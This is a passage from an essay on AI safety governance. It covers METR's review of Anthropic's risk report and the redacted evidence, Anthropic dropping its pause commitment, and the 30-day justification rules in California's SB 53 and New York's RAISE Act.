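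Secrecy was a further problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see. METR handled this better in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can at least learn from such a statement whether they are missing anything that matters.

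In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. He found the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outside reviewers can test that assumption only as far as the company lets them. METR has only the access that developers agree to give it, whereas Musk's lawyers could use a court's powers to obtain Brockman's notes.

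METR also reviewed Anthropic's evidence about risk, which is separate from whether changed circumstances justified dropping the pause commitment. Anthropic could have asked a panel to examine that claim in confidence and publish its conclusion before version 3 took effect. Even without a veto, the panel could have told readers whether the political climate was as bad, and the safeguards as difficult, as the company said.

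### Disclosure duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives some published safety frameworks legal force. A large developer of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer may change the framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

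New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It was amended to closely match California's law and now contains the same 30-day rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to give its reasons at least three months before it acts, but both laws let a developer give them up to a month after the new version applies. Neither law sets a standard for the justification. A developer could write that its competitors had become less careful, lower its own safeguards, and comply with the law by following the weaker version.

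The laws do more to prevent dishonest reasons than weak ones. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that invented a threat from a rival could face a penalty, but one that sincerely exaggerated an ordinary commercial rivalry might not.

SB 53's 30-day rule requires a developer to justify changes only to the framework it publishes to comply with the law. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but the rule did not cover that change because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is separate from its statutory framework. Anthropic explained the change anyway, on the day it took effect.
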